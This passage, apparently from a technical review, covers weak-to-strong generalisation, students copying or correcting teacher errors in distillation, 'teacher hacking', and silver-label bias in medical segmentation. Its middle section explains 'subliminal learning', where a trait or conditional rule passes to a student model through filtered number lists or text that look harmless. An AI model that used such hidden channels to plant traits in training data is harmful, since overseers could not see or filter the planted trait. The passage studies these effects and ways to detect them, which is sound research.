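2. Since s is already the closest member to t, the move can't reduce the distance: ‖s − t + λ(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖s − t‖².
3. Expand the left side and cancel the common term. This leaves 2λ⟨f − s, s − t⟩ + λ²‖f − s‖² ≥ 0.
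4. Divide by λ and let λ shrink to zero, which gives ⟨f − s, s − t⟩ ≥ 0.
5. The teacher's true error is ‖f − t‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² + 2⟨f − s, s − t⟩. The last term is not negative, so the teacher's true error is at least the student's true error plus the misfit.

Geometrically, s is the projection of t onto the set, and the angle at s between the truth and the teacher is at least a right angle. If the set is a straight line or a flat plane, the angle is exactly a right angle and the result is Pythagoras's theorem: 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. A silver test therefore exactly reverses the true ranking among students whose sets are flat in this way and all contain the truth.

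Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 artificial tasks, using a two-layer network to teach an eight-layer one. The student's improvement over its teacher almost exactly equalled the misfit.

### When a large misfit is a bad sign

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. A third student added to the example, which can use only position, lands on (0, 0.4), with a misfit of 1.69 and a true error of 1.16, more than four times the teacher's. It has the largest misfit of the three students only because it cannot learn the task.

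The same thing happened when Charikar and colleagues swapped the networks, so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. The misfit matched the accuracy the student lost relative to its teacher. Network size doesn't reliably predict whether a student will gain or lose accuracy. When pretrained on much less data, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and its misfit as a student again measured a loss.

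Few real students can represent the truth exactly. If the best function available to the student has a true error of ε, the bound gains a term proportional to √ε, so an ε of 0.01 adds 0.1 times a constant. Training on a finite number of examples adds another term. This term shrinks slowly, and cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many examples.

These terms showed up when Charikar and colleagues trained one pretrained chemistry model on labels from eight smaller teachers in turn, to predict how readily real molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases the student's true error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The teacher's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing a student, because the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error. Computing it requires the teacher's true error, and therefore gold labels.

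The convexity assumption can fail too. Suppose a student can represent only the truth, (1, 0), and one other point, (1.6, 0.7). The other point is closer to the teacher, so training selects it. Its misfit is 0.18 and its true error is 0.85, much worse than the teacher's. When all of a network's layers are trained, the set of functions it can represent is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it, although some experiments by Charikar and colleagues suggest that the pattern often still holds. The theorem also assumes that training has found the best fit. A student that stops after a few steps has a large misfit simply because its training is unfinished.

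The most direct check is to train the same student on gold labels, if there are enough of them, and see how much error remains.

| Misfit with the teacher | Error after training on gold labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The student can learn the task but is reproducing the teacher, errors included. |
| Large | Small | The student is probably leaving out some of the teacher's errors. |
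| Large | Large | The student is too weak for the task, or its training has gone wrong. |

### Misfit in classification

Most silver labels are classes, not numbers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p and q are two probabilities of a "yes" answer, the KL divergence is

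D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, differs from this only by an amount that does not depend on the model. Averaged over inputs, the new inequality is

D(truth‖student) ≤ D(truth‖teacher) − D(student‖teacher)

Swapping p and q in D(p‖q) changes the result. The guarantee requires a student that minimises D(student‖teacher), but ordinary training on soft labels minimises D(teacher‖student), so the guarantee doesn't apply to most students in use.

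Convexity also fails once a linear layer's outputs become probabilities, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k such layers. This adds an error term proportional to √(c/k) for c classes. They used 100 layers, which is plenty for two classes but gives little reassurance for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, GPT-2 taught larger versions of itself on four text datasets, and AlexNet, an old convolutional network, taught two newer image models. Students with a larger misfit had a lower loss on the true labels, but this is weaker support than it seems because they were also generally the more capable models. The misfit was also consistently larger than the improvement, which contradicts the inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to the student's limits, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When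 they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best such student, which the student class can represent by construction, misfit and improvement agreed much better.

### Why some mistakes are hard to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* what prevents a classifier from copying a mistake. They call it **pseudolabel correction** when a student is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

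One teacher labels every moon at the top right as a star, but no other moons. A convolutional student can't copy this mistake without mislabelling other moons too, which would reduce its overall agreement with the teacher. A fully connected student can treat the top right as a separate case, so it can copy the mistake without losing agreement elsewhere.

Two conditions help predict whether a student will correct its teacher's errors. The student must be **robust**, which means it gives the same answer for an input and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of a sentence or shifted copies of a picture. The data must also show **expansion**, which means the inputs the teacher got wrong have enough neighbours among those it got right. Formally, take any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs in one class that the student also gets right. If this set makes up a share u of the correctly labelled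 inputs in that class, its neighbours must make up more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones, where c is a constant.

Let p be the teacher's accuracy within the class. For a fully robust student that does not disagree with the teacher too often, the bound is

student's true error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + (1 − p)(1 − 3c/2)

Without expansion, c is 0 and the two kinds of error add up. If the teacher is 90% accurate, the student disagrees with it 8% of the time and c is 0.9, the student's true error is at most 4.5%, less than half the teacher's. Inputs on which the student is not robust add a penalty to this bound. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for students that are robust only on average.

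The test used film reviews and a very crude teacher, which called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns a sentence into numbers representing its meaning. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
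|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The same student corrected the teacher in one class and not in the other, as the bounds suggested. A student that only counts words could have done much worse. If it gave a large weight to each of the two words and none to any other, it would match all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

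Expansion is hard to use as a routine test. Measuring c requires knowing which labels are wrong, and Lang and colleagues also needed language models to write suitable paraphrases. Robustness is much easier to check because it requires no labels. A tester rewords a sentence or shifts a picture and sees whether the student changes its answer.

### How a teacher's inductive bias reaches the student

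A student can acquire preferences from its teacher as well as from its own architecture. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) studied this in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, using transformers and LSTMs. The models had to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the nearest noun, "cabinet", wrongly suggests a singular verb. LSTMs, which read words one at a time and carry forward a compressed memory, are better suited to this task than transformers.

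The table gives accuracy in per cent, with either ordinary training or training on a teacher's soft labels. Two of the students are transformers that Abnar and colleagues made more like an LSTM.

| Student | No teacher | Transformer teacher | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Transformer that can't look ahead | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| The same, reusing one layer's weights at every depth | 96.9 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
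| LSTM | 97.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 |

An LSTM teacher helped all three transformer students. It reduced the plain transformer's deficit by about a quarter and the two modified transformers' deficits by well over half. A student may therefore inherit more of a teacher's bias when its design is already similar to the teacher's, although three students are too few to establish this.

A plain transformer teacher, by contrast, made the LSTM about one point worse. The LSTM was still more accurate than its teacher, so it seems to have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But the teacher had trained on the same sentences, so its labels for them were probably better than its test accuracy suggests.

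Ren, Gao and colleagues (2021) write in *Co-advise* that a transformer image classifier taught by a large convolutional network mirrors that network's errors. To address this, they used two small teachers with different inductive biases, a convolutional network and an involution network (whose filters vary across the image).

On ImageNet, these teachers were 78.3% and 77.2% accurate, and their student reached 82.0%. A comparable transformer reached 81.2% with a single convolutional teacher that was 82.9% accurate, and 79.8% with no teacher. The students also learned from ImageNet's own labels, so the first student could have beaten its teachers without correcting their errors. But the comparison suggests that the type of teacher matters as well as its accuracy. In a smaller test, Ren and colleagues trained one convolutional teacher for longer, which raised its accuracy by 9% but barely changed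 the student's. Switching to a different type of teacher with similar accuracy had a clearer effect.

### Whether students copy wrong answers more than right ones

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025, revised 2026) measured copying directly in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. Their study covers more than 4,000 models, with 9 architectures and 7 datasets of images, sound and text. The students learned partly from the dataset's labels and partly from the teacher's soft labels, which had a weight w of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

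Two models that learn from the same data share some mistakes even if neither taught the other, so Mason-Williams and colleagues trained one group of control models with no teacher and another with a dummy teacher that gave every class the same probability. They then measured how much a real teacher raised the student's agreement with it, separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers. In the identity for label scores, these are the increases in a, the student's accuracy where the teacher is right, and in e, the error-copy rate.

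When the teacher had a clear effect, e generally rose more than a. The largest gap in the language experiments was for a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, where e rose by up to 10 percentage points and a by just over 2. Part of this imbalance may arise because control models already agree with most of the teacher's right answers, which leaves less room for a to rise.

The imbalance means that a silver test would overstate the students' progress, though it does not mean that they became less accurate. Results for one teacher on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, show this overstatement. All the models in this table are ResNet-50s.

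| How the student learned | Agreement with the teacher | Accuracy on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's labels only | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Real teacher, w = 0.9 | 86.4% | 64.2% |
| Dummy teacher, w = 0.5 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

If the teacher's answers were used as test labels, the real teacher's student would score more than 10 points higher than the dummy teacher's student, although its true accuracy is 1.5 points lower. Both students have the same architecture, so this reversal comes from the training method.

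The loss function helps to explain the copying. For a wrong class k, the gradient on the student's output is

qₖ − w × tₖ

where qₖ and tₖ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to that class. Without a teacher, training pushes qₖ towards zero. With one, it pushes qₖ towards w × tₖ. A teacher that fits its training labels perfectly adds almost nothing, because its tₖ is close to zero on every training example.

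This fits a surprising result on TinyImageNet, where the teacher with higher test accuracy passed on more of its errors. When the teacher was 99.98% accurate on its training data, e rose by only about 0.2 points. Randomly distorting the training pictures lowered that accuracy to 84% but raised the teacher's test accuracy from about 61% to 64%, and e then rose by about 12 points. Copying could be stronger still when a teacher labels new data, because the teacher has not memorised the right answers and the student has no other labels to learn from.

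Larger students copied more. As the width of a student language model grew from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the increase in a became about 2.4 times as large and the increase in e more than 5 times as large. Raising the temperature reduced both kinds of copying. At a temperature of 4, the largest increase in e for a smaller student fell from 6.3 points to 2.2, but the increase in a almost disappeared.

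Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted an error by training a teacher on text with "tha" in place of "the". On test prompts, a control student with no teacher wrote "tha" 106 times on average and "the" 665 times. With w at 0.9, the student wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's 454 and 285. With w at 0.1, the student hardly differed from the control.

Students did not always copy their teachers' errors. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 copied almost none of the errors of its larger ResNet-50 teacher, and results on photographs of house numbers varied by teacher. Each student was of the same general type as its teacher, so the study does not show which architectures copy the most.

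### Teacher hacking

The amount of copying can also change during training. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines **teacher hacking** as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. Such a student still matches its teacher on fresh data, unlike an overfitted one, so a validation set labelled by the teacher will not reveal the problem.

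For most language tasks there is no exact truth to measure against, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model to supply one:

1. The **oracle**, a language model with 3 billion parameters called Flan-T5-XL, defines the right answers.
2. The teacher and the student, both smaller T5 models, first learn from a limited number of the oracle's answers.
3. The student then learns from the teacher's soft labels on a larger set of prompts, for 50 passes through the data.

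Tiapkin and colleagues used prompts from real datasets for summarisation, translation and following instructions. On prompts kept out of training, they tracked how far the student's probabilities for possible answers were from the teacher's (the **proxy distance**) and from the oracle's (the **golden distance**).

In the main summarisation experiment, the teacher generated one answer per prompt in advance, and the student trained on this fixed set repeatedly. The proxy distance kept falling, but the golden distance fell at first and then rose. The golden distance also worsened on the other two tasks and with two other loss functions. It stayed stable for the first one to three passes through the data, so stopping early was enough to avoid the increase.

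Developers without an oracle can watch the proxy distance for a warning sign of hacking. When the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training, this distance followed a power law, which appears as a straight line when distance and training time are both plotted on logarithmic scales. With fixed data, the curve bent away from that line when hacking began. Ordinary overfitting also bends the curve, so a bend alone does not show that hacking has begun. In one pairing of a large teacher with a small student, the proxy distance rose slightly.

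The proxy metric can also miss differences between datasets. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the total number of answers the same but used a half or a fifth as many prompts, with several answers to each. The proxy curves barely changed, but the golden distance got worse as the prompts became less varied. The effect appeared in summarisation and instruction-following but hardly at all in translation, perhaps because the translation prompts were already short and similar.

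Using new answers generated during training prevented hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. In the summarisation task, replacing 10% of the fixed data with new answers from the student, still scored by the teacher, stopped the golden distance from rising. Replacing half avoided hacking completely. Preparing two or three answers per prompt in advance also helped, and can be used when generating answers during training is impractical.

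All of these students were T5 models, so the experiments don't show whether some architectures start hacking sooner than others. Fresh data don't remove the teacher's systematic errors, because the same teacher supplies the new labels. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would be just as far from the oracle.

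## Checking for hidden signals between related language models

Anyone with gold labels can find a teacher's wrong answers one at a time. Other patterns exist only across thousands of examples, and a student can learn them even when every example looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called **subliminal learning**, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, so a dataset that greatly changes a related student can have almost no effect on an unrelated one.

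### The basic experiment

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters:

1. Turn the model into a teacher with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. It begins: "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that breaks the format or hints at cats.
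3. Train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
4. Ask this student 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

Before training, the model answered "cat" 2% of the time. Afterwards it did so 68% of the time, averaged over six runs.

The trait can also be a conditional rule, which is more like a label artefact. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The student models learned only from the teacher's probabilities for number lists, but they answered in French to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and to none with a man's name.

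### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a short piece of mathematics. It uses the same gradients as the neural tangent kernel.

1. Teacher and student both start with weights θ₀. A small change Δ turns the first copy into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's outputs then shift by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.
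2. The student, still at θ₀, trains to match the teacher's outputs on that input. With a squared-error loss and a step of size η, its weights change by ηJ′JΔ.
3. To see whether the two changes agree, multiply them together: Δ′(ηJ′JΔ) = η‖JΔ‖². This is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative.
4. If Δ was itself a training step on some task, such as naming cats, a small enough student step also lowers the loss on that task, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

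These steps don't depend on what the input is about, so imitating the teacher on lists of numbers pulls the student towards the whole change made to the teacher, including the part that concerns cats.

If the student has different starting weights, its gradients also differ, so the product in step 3 is no longer a squared length and can have either sign. This is true even if both networks have the same architecture, because a given weight may have a different function in each.

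Cloud and colleagues illustrate the argument with a toy experiment. A small network has ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no task. The teacher learns to recognise digits. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on pictures of random noise. The student classifies more than half of the digits correctly, although it has never trained on one.

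The argument covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, while real students are trained for many steps, usually on sampled text alone. It also doesn't establish how large the effect is. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. When they trained all the weights, the student named cats 3% of the time. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. The addition's rank limits how many directions the change can take. At rank 1, the lowest possible, the student named cats 87% of the time.

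### What passes from teacher to student

In the basic experiment, a system prompt creates the teacher's preference, so the teacher's weights never change. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt works largely like a **steering vector**, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector during training. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. They also added the vector to a model with no system prompt, and that model's lists passed the preference on.

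Some effects of a steering vector are ones any reader would recognise, such as more mentions of cats, while others are accidents of one model's weights, such as a slight change in how often it produces certain numbers. Filtering removes only the first kind. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a result consistent with this account. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which gives them more accidental connections in common, made the transfer substantially stronger.

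If the remaining signal consists of accidental features of one model, a model from another family should detect little of it. Blank and colleagues tested this with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Steering OLMo with its own vectors for a set of traits made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. Between two variants of OLMo, the vectors helped each predict the other's numbers.

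The steering vector does not fully explain the effect. Dubiński and colleagues used unrelated text to teach a Qwen model to count letters, and the best single vector they could find reproduced only part of the skill.

### Tests between families

Blank and colleagues then trained Qwen students on OLMo's number lists and OLMo students on Qwen's. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's animal before and after training.

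| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 2.0% → 1.2% | 10.1% → 5.2% | 8.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.5% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 13.2% | 11.3% → 6.2% |

They concluded that no transfer occurred, and none of these results resembles the jump from 2% to 68% within Qwen. However, four of the six rates fell by 40% or more, which suggests that training on number lists changes a model's answers about animals whatever the teacher prefers. This fall could hide a small transfer, so a control student trained on lists from a neutral teacher would have been a better baseline than the untrained model.

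The 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher also had no clear effect on Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes, even though they belong to the same family. The students' rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. These models share a developer and a general design, but not their weights.

The letter-counting experiment has the controls that the animal tests lack. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions and removed anything about letters or spelling. A Qwen3.6 student trained on these answers improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When LoRA was applied only to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student's accuracy reached 59.8%.

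A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the untrained model. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so an inability to learn the task doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The test covers only one pair of families in one direction.

### Counting exceedances

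Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between model families. They used small models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, because some of these differ only in their random initial weights or in the order of their training data. The teacher models learned to prefer an animal and then wrote number lists. The researchers measured a student model's preference by the probability it gave to the animal's name after openings such as "My favorite animal species is the".

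Transfer between different models appeared only under some training settings, so an average over all of them could have hidden it. Tang and colleagues counted **exceedances** instead:

1. For each pairing of a teacher's base model with a student's, train students on the biased teachers' lists under 30 to 56 different settings.
2. Under each setting, also train one control student on lists from the same base model without the preference.
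3. Find the highest probability that any control in the pairing gives to the animal.
4. Count the students that beat it. If the highest control is at 3%, a student at 5% counts and a student at 2.9% does not.
5. To see what chance would produce, pick at random which run under each setting plays the control, count again, and repeat 20,000 times.

When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs were exceedances. Between Pythia and OLMo, the share was 14%. Chance would rarely give more than about 4% in either case, so the transfer across families was real but much less dependable. The effect was also much smaller, as the results for dogs show. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of "dog" over the matched control, among the exceedances only.

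| Teacher and student | Exceedances | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 96% | 49.0 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 54% | 10.4 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 28% | 3.3 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 14% | 5.6 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of the effect disappeared when two models started from identical random weights but were trained on the same data in a different order. The "common starting point" in the mathematical argument is therefore best read as the pretrained weights from which both teacher and student are fine-tuned. Sharing only the initial random weights still helped in Pythia, but Tang and colleagues detected no benefit in OLMo.

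Architecture seems to matter little by comparison. Pairs of Pythia models with the same architecture but different initial weights and data order produced exceedances about as often as pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. The comparison is rough because the Pythia-only pairs had to exceed more controls and their successful students gained more.

An exceedance count shows that transfer occurs under some settings, but it doesn't show that a typical student will exhibit it. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training had damaged the students' general ability to predict text, although transfer was detectable much earlier.

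### Why the results disagree

The kind of data explains part of the disagreement. Number lists leave little room for meaning, whereas ordinary text can contain hints that any model can learn from. In 2026, Draganov and colleagues found that preferences passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions. Feng and colleagues examined the part of that dataset produced by a teacher that favoured Catholicism and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A newer model, used as a filter, rejected about half of a sample of those answers, but only 2% of the others. Students trained on data that had passed this stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1, so some of the apparently hidden signal came from readable hints that the first filter had missed.

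In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write the text and learn from soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and among Pythia models of the same size, students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. But the soft labels included the teacher's probability for the word "bear", even where the text never mentioned bears. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, transfer from the smaller Pythia to a larger one almost disappeared. A developer who trains on soft labels can't assume that choosing a student from another family will prevent the teacher's traits from passing on.

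The choice of trait also affects whether a test can detect a hidden signal. A rise of two percentage points in a preference can be measurable, but a student model that has become slightly better at counting letters may still get no more answers right. Some preferences also transfer poorly even within one model. Feng and colleagues could transfer a liking for frogs, rabbits and kangaroos to Qwen, but could not reliably transfer one for leopards.

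Tang and colleagues used much smaller models than the other two studies, but model size can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on one million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named them in 57% to 80% of answers. Feng and colleagues ran each setting only once, though a smaller version of the experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap. Blank and colleagues' standard recipe uses 10,000 lists, a hundredth as many, so their test may have been too small to detect an effect as small as Llama's.

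A test can also miss a transfer if it measures only the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 related traits at a time, with teacher and student always from the same base model. In 75% of cases, the trait that increased most in the student was not the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald".

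A student model may also pick up the topic of its teacher's preference but not the attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Two of the three students almost never named a cat when asked which animal they hated, so a test limited to that question would have missed the effect in both.

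*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect in Qwen weakened or vanished when the system prompt used for testing differed from the one used in training.

### Using an unrelated student as a check

A developer who suspects that a dataset written by a language model carries a hidden trait can train two students on it, one with the teacher's starting weights and one from another model family, and compare them. Each student needs a control trained on the same prompts with answers from a model that lacks the trait. The developer also needs to show that the unrelated student can learn the trait when taught directly, as Nemotron did with letter counting.

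If only the related student acquires the trait, the data probably contain a signal specific to the teacher's family, or more precisely to its weights. If the unrelated student acquires it too, the cause is more likely to be content that any model can use, such as telltale words or soft-label probabilities, and better filtering may help.

The data may still carry a hidden signal even if the unrelated student acquires nothing. The related student may have changed, and the unrelated one may need more examples, a different learning rate or a different question before an effect shows. It may also be a poor learner of such signals. In the soft-label tests, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them, so a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

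The check also requires the developer to know which trait to look for. If the student was trained with LoRA, translating the change in its weights into words can help. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student they tested this way.

Most of these studies measure traits such as a favourite animal, not inflated benchmark scores. The letter-counting result is closer to a benchmark score, but the student actually improved at the task. None of the experiments tests whether a student gains credit for repeating its teacher's mistakes, or whether language models favour related models when they judge answers or write test questions.

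Two copies of one model share both weights and architecture, so a strong effect between them can't show that the architecture caused it. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train students of several architectures on the same teacher's data. They would also have to match the students for size and pretraining data, and make sure that none shares weights with the teacher.

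## Scoring students against independent labels

To compare the students fairly, a tester has to know where the test labels came from and have enough gold ones. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where experts can take hours to label one structure in a scan and many datasets mix expert labels with machine-made ones. The usual task is **segmentation**, marking every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) that belongs to a given organ or bone.

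### A record for each label

A useful record answers four questions:

1. Which model proposed the label, and in which version?
2. What did that model learn from?
3. Did a person draw the label from scratch, edit the model's proposal or leave it unchecked?
4. Do the test labels come from the same source as the training labels?

In *TotalSegmentator*, Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) give most of this information for the 1,204 body scans they used to train a model of the same name. They used nnU-Net, software that automatically configures a U-Net (a convolutional network for segmentation) for each dataset.

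| Item in the record | TotalSegmentator's labels |
|---|---|
| Proposing model | Public models for some structures, then three successive nnU-Nets |
| Its training data | For the nnU-Nets, corrected labels from 5, then 20, then 100 patients |
| Human part | Annotators reviewed every scan and corrected it where needed |
| Same source for the test labels? | Yes |

All of these labels are silver, including those in the test set. Wasserthal and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they trained the final model from scratch, independently of the nnU-Nets that had helped with the labelling. They also argue that a purely manual test set would have differed in style from the training labels and so added more bias. The point about style is reasonable, since a model's score shouldn't drop because one annotator draws boundaries slightly further out. But a fresh nnU-Net has the same architecture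 as the old ones and may easily learn their mistakes, including any that the annotators overlooked.

One dataset may need several records. According to *CT-ORG, a new dataset for multiple organ segmentation in computed tomography*, people annotated the liver by hand in both the training and the test scans. For the lungs, a simple algorithm made the training labels and people made the test labels. For the bones, people made even the test labels by correcting the algorithm's output. The bone score is therefore the only one that a student can raise by copying the algorithm's mistakes.

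The record should also include any automatic clean-up. *VIBESegmentator* names the three models used to make its first draft of MRI labels and describes the four radiologists who worked on the corrections. It also reports that filling the gaps between neighbouring structures shifted some boundaries slightly.

Users can trace a label through several datasets if they know the version number of the model that made it. *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) reports that TotalSegmentator 1.5.6 segmented 126,088 series of chest images. Anyone who trains on these segmentations can trace them back to TotalSegmentator's own training labels, and from there to the nnU-Nets that proposed many of those labels.

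### When the record is missing

A tester who can't find out how a label was made should ask the publisher. If that fails, it is safest to treat the label as silver and report any score against it as a label score.

Agreement among several models is a poor substitute for independent labels. In *In search of truth*, Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) compared six open segmentation models on 18 series of chest images that had no expert labels. For each structure, they measured how closely each model matched a consensus made up of the voxels that all six models had marked. This quickly exposed obvious failures, such as malformed ribs and vertebrae. But five of the six models had trained on TotalSegmentator's data, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If those five all miss the end of a rib, the consensus will miss it too, and the sixth model will score lower for including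 it.

A better check is to have experts label a random sample without seeing any machine output. The tester can then score the same predictions against both the expert labels and the machine labels.

### The same predictions against two sets of labels

In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) made this kind of comparison with MRI scans of the neck. Their dataset, CSpineSeg, has expert labels for about 40% of its scans, which a researcher drafted and a radiologist revised. A model trained on these labels segmented the remaining scans, and nobody reviewed its output.

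Since no scan had both kinds of label, Juni and colleagues made the second kind themselves:

1. They trained a student, an nnU-Net, on 318 scans with expert labels and 480 with the dataset's machine-made labels.
2. They trained a teacher, another nnU-Net, on 288 scans with expert labels only.
3. The teacher labelled 76 expert-labelled scans that neither model had trained on.
4. They scored the student's predictions for those 76 scans against the experts' labels, and then scored the same predictions against the teacher's.

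The score was **Dice**, a measure of overlap:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of voxels that both the student and the reference label mark, FP the number that only the student marks, and FN the number that only the reference marks. Dice is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the student marks 100 voxels, the reference marks 110 and they share 90, Dice is 180/210, or 0.857.

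The same number of wrong voxels lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one. Twenty extra voxels lower a perfect score to 0.99 for a structure of 1,000 voxels, but to 0.91 for one of 100. Men's vertebrae and discs were almost a quarter larger than women's in this dataset, so Juni and colleagues also used a version of Dice that adjusts for size.

| Student's result on the 76 scans | Against experts | Against the teacher |
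|---|---|---|
| Average Dice | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Gap between best and worst age group | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Significant fairness tests, of 63 | 0 | 11 |

The student's predictions were identical in both columns, so the difference of almost 8 points (hundredths of Dice) comes entirely from the labels. The student and teacher had learned partly from the same expert labels and probably shared many errors. Experts also draw boundaries inconsistently, so some of the difference may come from variation in their labels rather than the student's mistakes.

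The model that made CSpineSeg's published labels was unavailable, so the teacher was a reconstruction, though it seems to have been a good one. The full test set contained another 152 scans with only the published machine labels, and the reported averages imply that the student scored about 0.972 on those.

The 63 fairness tests checked whether the student was less accurate for some groups of patients, defined by sex, race or age, with a correction for the number of tests. All 11 significant results concerned age. Patients aged 60 or over had the lowest scores against both sets of labels. The gap was smaller against the teacher's labels, but it was statistically significant only against those labels. Another fairness measure compared the share of scans in each group that scored above 0.8. Every scan did so against the teacher's labels, so this measure showed no difference between groups.

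Juni and colleagues attribute the significant results to the fourfold fall in spread, which makes a small gap easier to detect, but this can't be the whole explanation. The gap shrank by about as much as the spread did, and the test for age differences uses only the order of the scores, which uniform shrinkage leaves unchanged. The teacher's labels must also have reordered the scans. Perhaps the expert labels vary from scan to scan for reasons unrelated to age, which hides the trend.

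They recommend comparing the student's scores against the test labels with its scores against expert labels. If the scores against the test labels are both much higher and much less spread out, they treat this as a warning that the test labels are too close to the student. This check requires some expert labels.

The result shows that a related teacher can inflate a score. Because every model in the study was an nnU-Net, it does not show that one architecture gains more than another. A transformer trained on the same expert labels might have gained just as much.

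### A teacher trained on outside data

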